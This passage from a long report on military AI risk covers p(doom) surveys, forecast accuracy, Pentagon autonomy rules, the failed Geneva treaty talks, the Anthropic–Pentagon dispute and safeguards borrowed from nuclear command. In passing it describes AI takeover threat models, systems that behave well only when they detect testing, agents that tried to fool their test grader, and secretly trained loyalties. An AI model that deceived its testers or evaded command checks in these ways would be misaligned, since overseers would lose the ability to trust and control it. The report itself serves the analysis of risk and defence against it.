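Readers can also use the breakdown to update the estimate. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that few people would leave the first premise at 65 per cent. Raising that premise alone to 100 per cent gives an estimate of 7.9 per cent, and raising the second to 100 as well gives 9.9 per cent. The remaining disagreement is about alignment and whether people could contain the damage, and better AI does not resolve either question.

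Weapons matter mainly at Carlsmith's fifth premise. He lists nuclear weapons, armed drones, money, hacking and persuasion among the means a system might use, and adds that it might rely heavily on peaceful ones. His 40 per cent estimate covers all of these means, so it is not an estimate for a military takeover alone.

### Superforecasters against experts

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, brought together 169 people to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on one of these dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting near-term events. They argued in teams, and the organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups' estimates were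 meant to converge.

The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Neither group was obviously more reliable, because experts might be too close to the subject and superforecasters' records are on questions that resolve within a few years.

The institute later checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests. The experts had given 21, 25 and 44 per cent, and the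 superforecasters 9, 7 and 20 per cent.

This weakens the 0.38 per cent estimate but doesn't refute it, because a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that it will never turn on people. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, so its estimates are dated.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Many newer estimates come from individuals, and they vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). That survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, but people who are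 already worried are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

In September 2026 several AI researchers publicly gave alarming estimates of the risk from AI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, an estimate unusual for its near date (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

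These people know the technology well, but they chose to speak, and self-selection can shift an average a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent from a Harvard audience. The researchers who answered almost the same question for AI Impacts had a mean of 16.2 per cent.

A broader survey in November 2026 found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, about 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion has probably shifted, but the two questions differ too much to measure the change.

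Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. These answers shouldn't count as 241 further opinions, because the models were trained on much the same human writing, including the surveys themselves, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters.

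### What the questions leave out

None of these numbers is the probability of a military takeover. The common wording combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so it includes an AI system ruling a living population, and also an AI-designed disease that kills everyone without any AI system taking power. It excludes most AI-enabled coups, as well as a case where AI systems capture a country for a month and people then win it back. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power.

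The estimates almost entirely omit near-term military harm. Grace and colleagues did ask respondents how much concern eleven dangers deserved over the next thirty years, which put very different harms on one scale. False information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. None of the five highest-rated dangers was about armies at war. Ratings of concern also combine a harm's likelihood with its severity.

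Kauk required models to pick the most likely cause of a catastrophe. AI systems escaping control accounted for 88 per cent of the answers and an AI race for 10 per cent. The race category included both automated warfare that spirals out of control and companies replacing their workers. The question was only about extinction or something similar, so the results don't cover wars that humanity would survive.

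The best comparison is old. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran an informal survey of experts on global catastrophes at a conference in Oxford. They asked about several dangers at three levels of severity, all before 2100. These are the median answers for war and AI:

| Danger | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
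| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Survey respondents rated war almost ten times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but slightly less likely to kill everyone. The survey is eighteen years old, so its exact figures are unreliable, and it did not separate out wars that AI makes worse. It still shows that whether war or AI is the more likely cause of a catastrophe depends on how severe the catastrophe has to be.

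ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, ranks the risks similarly but does not put them on a common scale. He thinks nuclear war could kill billions but is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and that losing control of a superhuman AI system is the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the risk from unaligned AI over the coming century, but warns that such figures involve some guesswork because there are no similar extinctions to learn from.

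### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

People can check forecasts of what AI will be able to do, unlike forecasts of human extinction. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered another AI Impacts survey. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids.

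Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and took part in a forecasting panel, included this in a scoring of the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern on most measures of what AI can do and earn:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
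| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did on the two tests. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

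Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close to the results, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where forecasters expected a score of 62 per cent and AI reached 82 per cent. This miss matters because hacking would help an AI take over more than mathematics would.

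Most forecasters were also roughly right about how quickly AI would change the economy, expecting no large effects on national output or employment yet, but they underestimated how quickly its capabilities would improve. A takeover forecast has to estimate both speeds. The slow economic change is consistent with what is known about how slowly armies adopt new equipment.

Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in 2022, but they have since changed their minds. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

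The exact question matters here too. The Forecasting Research Institute once presented a result from its panel as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events looked most like the rapid scenario. A panellist who is nearly certain that progress won't be rapid could still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a note to its *Introducing LEAP*.

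### When general AI might arrive

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The previous year's survey had put that date at 2060. People at the leading companies now predict much earlier dates. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, provisionally 65 per cent, according to the news site Digg. DeepMind benefits when people believe such forecasts, but company leaders have recently been more accurate than the sceptics by Todd's scoring.

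The *AI 2027* scenario has also held up fairly well. Todd reports, from an update by its authors, that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, the loss of control that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would come between spring 2028 and early 2029, and its violent ending would move from 2030 to 2031 or 2032. These dates only adjust the scenario's timing, and its later events need not happen even if AI progresses as it describes.

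The most specific forecast about weapons comes from David Petraeus, a former CIA director. He expects that by 2030 there will be autonomous systems, the beginning of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems", and AI staff officers who never sleep. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) describes the network he envisions, in which sensors report to a central command system that directs weapons with little or no human involvement. This is close to the hypothetical drone swarm with an AI system at its headquarters. But Petraeus also says that the United States has not yet made some of the institutional changes it would need, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says that humans will always make the final decision to shoot.

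Petraeus forecasts when armies will give AI the opportunity to take over, and Hassabis and Legg forecast when somebody will build a system with the ability. None of these dates is for a takeover itself, which would also require a system that seeks power and people who fail to stop it. Even if systems with the ability are certain to exist, Carlsmith's figures imply about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070.

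There may also be a long delay between a capability and its use. AI Impacts told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". When it asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50 per cent date moved from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but suggest that some people may have thought of physical work, or of adoption despite the instruction. A takeover by force would depend on both physical work and adoption.

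The danger could also come before human-level AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that AI could conceivably cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. A system that was excellent at hacking but poor at everything else would not meet Hassabis's definition, yet it could still do enormous damage.

### A later risk can be the likelier one

Suppose that a military AI disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, starting now. A takeover is impossible for five years and then has a 3 per cent chance each year. These numbers are invented too. The chance that a disaster happens at least once in ten years is 1 minus the chance that it never does:

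- Steady risk: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent
- Delayed risk: 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14.1 per cent

| By the end of year | Steady risk | Delayed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0% |
| 7 | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 14.1% |

The takeover is more likely than the steady risk over the decade, but it overtakes the steady risk only during the eighth year. An official with a four-year term and a parent of small children could therefore rank the two differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

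The ranking can reverse again when severity is counted. Multiplying the chance of each event by the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths, an average over all the ways the decade could go.

| Event | Chance over ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady risk: a border fight between drone swarms | 9.6% | 10,000 | 960 |
| Steady risk: a nuclear war | 9.6% | 2 billion | 190 million |
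| Delayed risk: a takeover that meets little resistance | 14.1% | 1 million | 140,000 |
| Delayed risk: a takeover that kills everyone | 14.1% | 8 billion | 1.1 billion |

If the military disaster is a nuclear war and the takeover meets little resistance, the steady risk is more than 1,000 times worse by this measure, although it is less likely. If the takeover kills everyone, it is about six times worse than the nuclear war. The figure of 2 billion deaths is one team's estimate for a war between India and Pakistan. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites it alongside another team's prediction of less smoke and a milder famine.

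Expected deaths are a crude measure. A takeover that killed no one would add nothing to the total, even if people never governed themselves again, and extinction would add only the people alive at the time. The steady 1 per cent also suits rare disasters much better than ordinary mistakes. Armies that use AI to pick thousands of targets will almost certainly kill some civilians in error every year, and those deaths add up even though no single event is large enough to be included in a forecasting survey.

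## Rules and safeguards, 2012 to 2026

Governments can reduce all of these risks by limiting what their armies automate. Most of the rules they have discussed concern how much human judgement must go into an attack, but a coup or a takeover would require more than attacks.

### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which Scharre helped write, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It mainly requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons. It also does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in every engagement, so Scharre was right on this point and Annett and Giordano were wrong. A commander who understands a weapon and decides when and where to switch it on can satisfy the directive.

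Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the need is urgent. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, so a new weapon like the Patriot, which killed three friendly airmen in 2003, would probably not need a review.

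The Pentagon's 2025 cuts removed most of the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, though the testing rules look strict. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* quotes the standard, which includes "realistic system developmental and operational test and evaluation".

A bigger gap is that the directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems such as Maven. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from an American think tank, warns that these systems can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that somebody who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping them. An army could approve targets this way and still comply fully with the directive.

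The 2023 version still seems to be in force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating that version's definitions, because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The classification matters because a weapon that counts as semi-autonomous skips the senior review.

The directive is an internal policy that a defence secretary can rewrite. Hegseth has so far focused on speed. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

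### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

In November 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, agreed to start international talks on autonomous weapons. They held their first meeting in 2014, set up a group of government experts that first met in 2017, and adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the review conference of November 2026.

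The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. It banned blinding lasers in 1995, but according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), it has made no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.)

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the review conference to start negotiations on a binding treaty and finish them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny. A larger group backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist, a legal news service, uses the weaker description "supporting or open to" a binding instrument.

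The supporters argued that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross agreed and called on states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons, and on the Monday it blocked the conference's agenda.

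Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the week:

1. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
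4. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about two in the morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. In the last hours, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate said he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The United States had helped to weaken the text earlier, so Løvold is right to name both countries, but by his account Russia refused the final compromise.

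Diplomats "negotiate" a text that governments expect to adopt, but they can "elaborate" one for two years without that expectation. An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, and the members will choose only when the drafting is finished. Russia or the United States could therefore win concessions on the content for two years and still veto a binding form. Without the reference to prohibitions, the instrument does not have to forbid anything.

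Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This view has some basis, because the experts were previously asked to draft elements of an instrument and now have to draft a whole one. But Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to look outside the CCW.

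Governments that could not get a full ban on anti-personnel mines through the CCW negotiated one separately in 1997, and did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties took effect without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage smaller armies and embarrass larger ones, but it would do little to prevent a flash war between countries that had not joined.

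### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because there was no new treaty and the directive was permissive, some of the firmest limits on military AI in early 2026 were in a company's terms of service. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

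On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that somebody might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

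Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. A promise to stay within the law offers little protection if the law is out of date. It also offers little protection against autonomous weapons, because American policy permits those that pass review, so "all lawful uses" would include them.

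The Pentagon's case was mostly about who decides how the military uses Claude. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, says a company can decline the military's business but should not become embedded in its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who makes bad decisions about war, but they have no say over Anthropic's management. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over a principle and future uses rather than current plans.

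Emil Michael, the under secretary who conducted the talks, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. A commander under attack could hardly be expected to make such a call.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the designation was baseless and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive,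 Dario Amodei, to say he thought they were "very close" on a possible contract.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation defines risk more broadly, and the majority read it as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. In response to evidence that Anthropic had no off switch, the majority said that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply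 chain risk* (2026) reports.

The rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. Together they allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own supply chain but not to impose the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree.

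Neither court ruled on whether it is wise to let AI kill without supervision. Anthropic's clause was a weak safeguard because the company could not detect a breach, and Hegseth told it that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

The appeals court's point about training applies to every developer, because all of them shape their models in ways that the customer cannot fully inspect. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A company that agreed to every contract term but secretly trained its model to serve somebody else, as in Forethought's study of coups, would be far more dangerous than one that openly refused a term, and harder to identify. Removing Anthropic does not protect the government against such a company.

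### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear weapons already give a few people control of overwhelming force. Torges suggests borrowing three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command to keep automated armies from having a single point of failure.

**Integrity of command** means that weapons act only on genuine orders. American nuclear weapons have locks that open only with a code, and an army could give each drone a way to check a digital signature on every order. This would stop a hacker who sends false orders. It would also help against a misaligned AI system outside the chain of command, but much less against one inside it. An AI system that does a colonel's job has to turn "defend the capital" into dozens of smaller orders, and if it adds one of its own, that order will also have a valid signature and pass the drones' check.

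**Containment** means limiting how much of the force one person, machine or fault can reach. If the imaginary army with 64 weapons replaced its four colonels with four different AI models instead of copies of one, a single misaligned model would control only 16 weapons, half the number the plotting general needed. The general would still command all four models, so this change would not stop him unless the army also divided the top command.

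**Soundness of command** means checking whether a genuine order is a good one. An army could require a second person to agree before it commits a large force, or program its machines to reject orders that fail a narrow test such as legality. For example, drones might be programmed to reject orders to attack anything inside their own country unless both the government and parliament had authorised the attack. A broader test would be harder to build, and an enemy could exploit it by making a lawful attack look unlawful.

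Torges expects armies to adopt the first two fairly willingly, because they protect the commander's control. Commanders tend to resist the third because it limits them, and it usually requires their consent. American nuclear practice fits this pattern. Two officers have to act together to launch a land-based missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

He may be too optimistic about containment, because one system for the whole force costs less than four, and drones fight better when they share everything than when they are kept apart.

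### Which safeguard helps against which danger?

The table compares Torges's three safeguards with testing, human approval and a treaty. The judgements are rough and assume that an army applies each safeguard properly.

| Safeguard | Error | Escalation | Coup | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Little | Stops false orders only | Stops outsiders, but protects a plotting commander | Partly |
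| Containment | Limits the damage | Limits how many weapons join in | Only if it divides the top command too | Yes, if systems have different flaws |
| Soundness of command | Partly | Yes, if there is time | Yes | Partly |
| Testing | Yes | Partly | Only if testers look for secret loyalties | Partly |
| Human approval | Partly | Partly | Yes, if many people can refuse | Yes, while weapons need it |
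| A treaty | Partly | Yes, between members | Little | Indirectly |

Testing works best against error, because engineers can drive a bus past the software and see what it does. Escalation is harder to test because the outcome depends on a rival's software, which they don't have. Testing is also less reliable against takeover, because a capable system might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool the program that graded their test.

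Human approval, by contrast, is unreliable against errors when an officer has only seconds for each target, but even a hurried officer would probably notice an order to bomb parliament. Officers who are poor at catching mistaken targets could still be a good defence against a coup if the plotter needs many of them. An army that removed them because they rarely corrected the software would be overlooking their possible value against a coup.

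A treaty is the only one of the six safeguards that could slow both sides of a border fight at once. It would barely restrain a general already breaking the law, though he would have fewer autonomous weapons to use if his country had obeyed it. Its main benefit against an AI takeover would be to delay armies from giving AI control of their weapons.

### The quarrel over attention

People who worry about one of these dangers sometimes accuse those who worry about the other of wasting scarce attention. In September 2026, when warnings about extinction were all over the news, the socialist magazine Jacobin complained that debates about whether AI would someday kill everyone were obscuring the fact that AI weapons were already killing people. The complaint appeared in its introduction to *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash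 University who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

A New York Times report that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer prompted the interview. Sparrow's account was more cautious than Jacobin's headline. He doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because somebody had aimed it at a particular petrol station before its software found the propane tanks. He also pointed out that Israel's Harpy weapon had long been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself. The civilian deaths seemed new to him, as did the drone's use of a widely available chip, which meant others could copy it. He thinks machines will take over more and more decisions about targets unless people act together to prevent it.

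The killing already under way is a strong reason to work on military AI now, but a weaker reason to stop discussing AI takeover, unless that discussion actually displaces discussion of military AI.

Steckler thinks that a takeover is improbable and that work on present risks also reduces distant ones. The table mostly supports him. Careful testing, limits on what one system can reach and officers with real authority to refuse would save lives this year and make a takeover harder. On this view, people who disagree about how likely a takeover is can support many of the same measures, as Baum argued in 2018.

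The reply is that nobody has a near-term reason to fund some of the precautions against takeover. An army that wants fewer wrong strikes has good reason to test whether its software recognises a bus. It has little reason to investigate whether a model's consistently good performance conceals a problem, or to buy four different models when one is slightly better than the rest. If people worked only on present harms, these precautions might come late or never.

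Torges's account complicates the reply. He thinks commanders will want protection against misaligned systems because such systems threaten their own control. By his reasoning, soundness of command is the precaution most likely to lack a sponsor, though it matters most for preventing a coup. Near-term benefits don't guarantee a sponsor either. People are dying now, yet Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, found that armies rarely ask for tools to prevent such harm.

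For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the journal PNAS, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about extinction distract the public. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines and then asked how much various risks from AI worried them. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some covered its immediate effects on society, and some covered its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

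The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw.

This is good evidence that the public doesn't have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It is less relevant to newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. The experiments were also about AI in general rather than weapons, and a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage. At least one organisation has worked on both concerns. The Future of Life Institute published open letters on advanced AI and on autonomous weapons in 2015, and was still calling for a weapons treaty in Geneva in November 2026. Its president, Max Tegmark, dismissed the result there as "an empty agreement".
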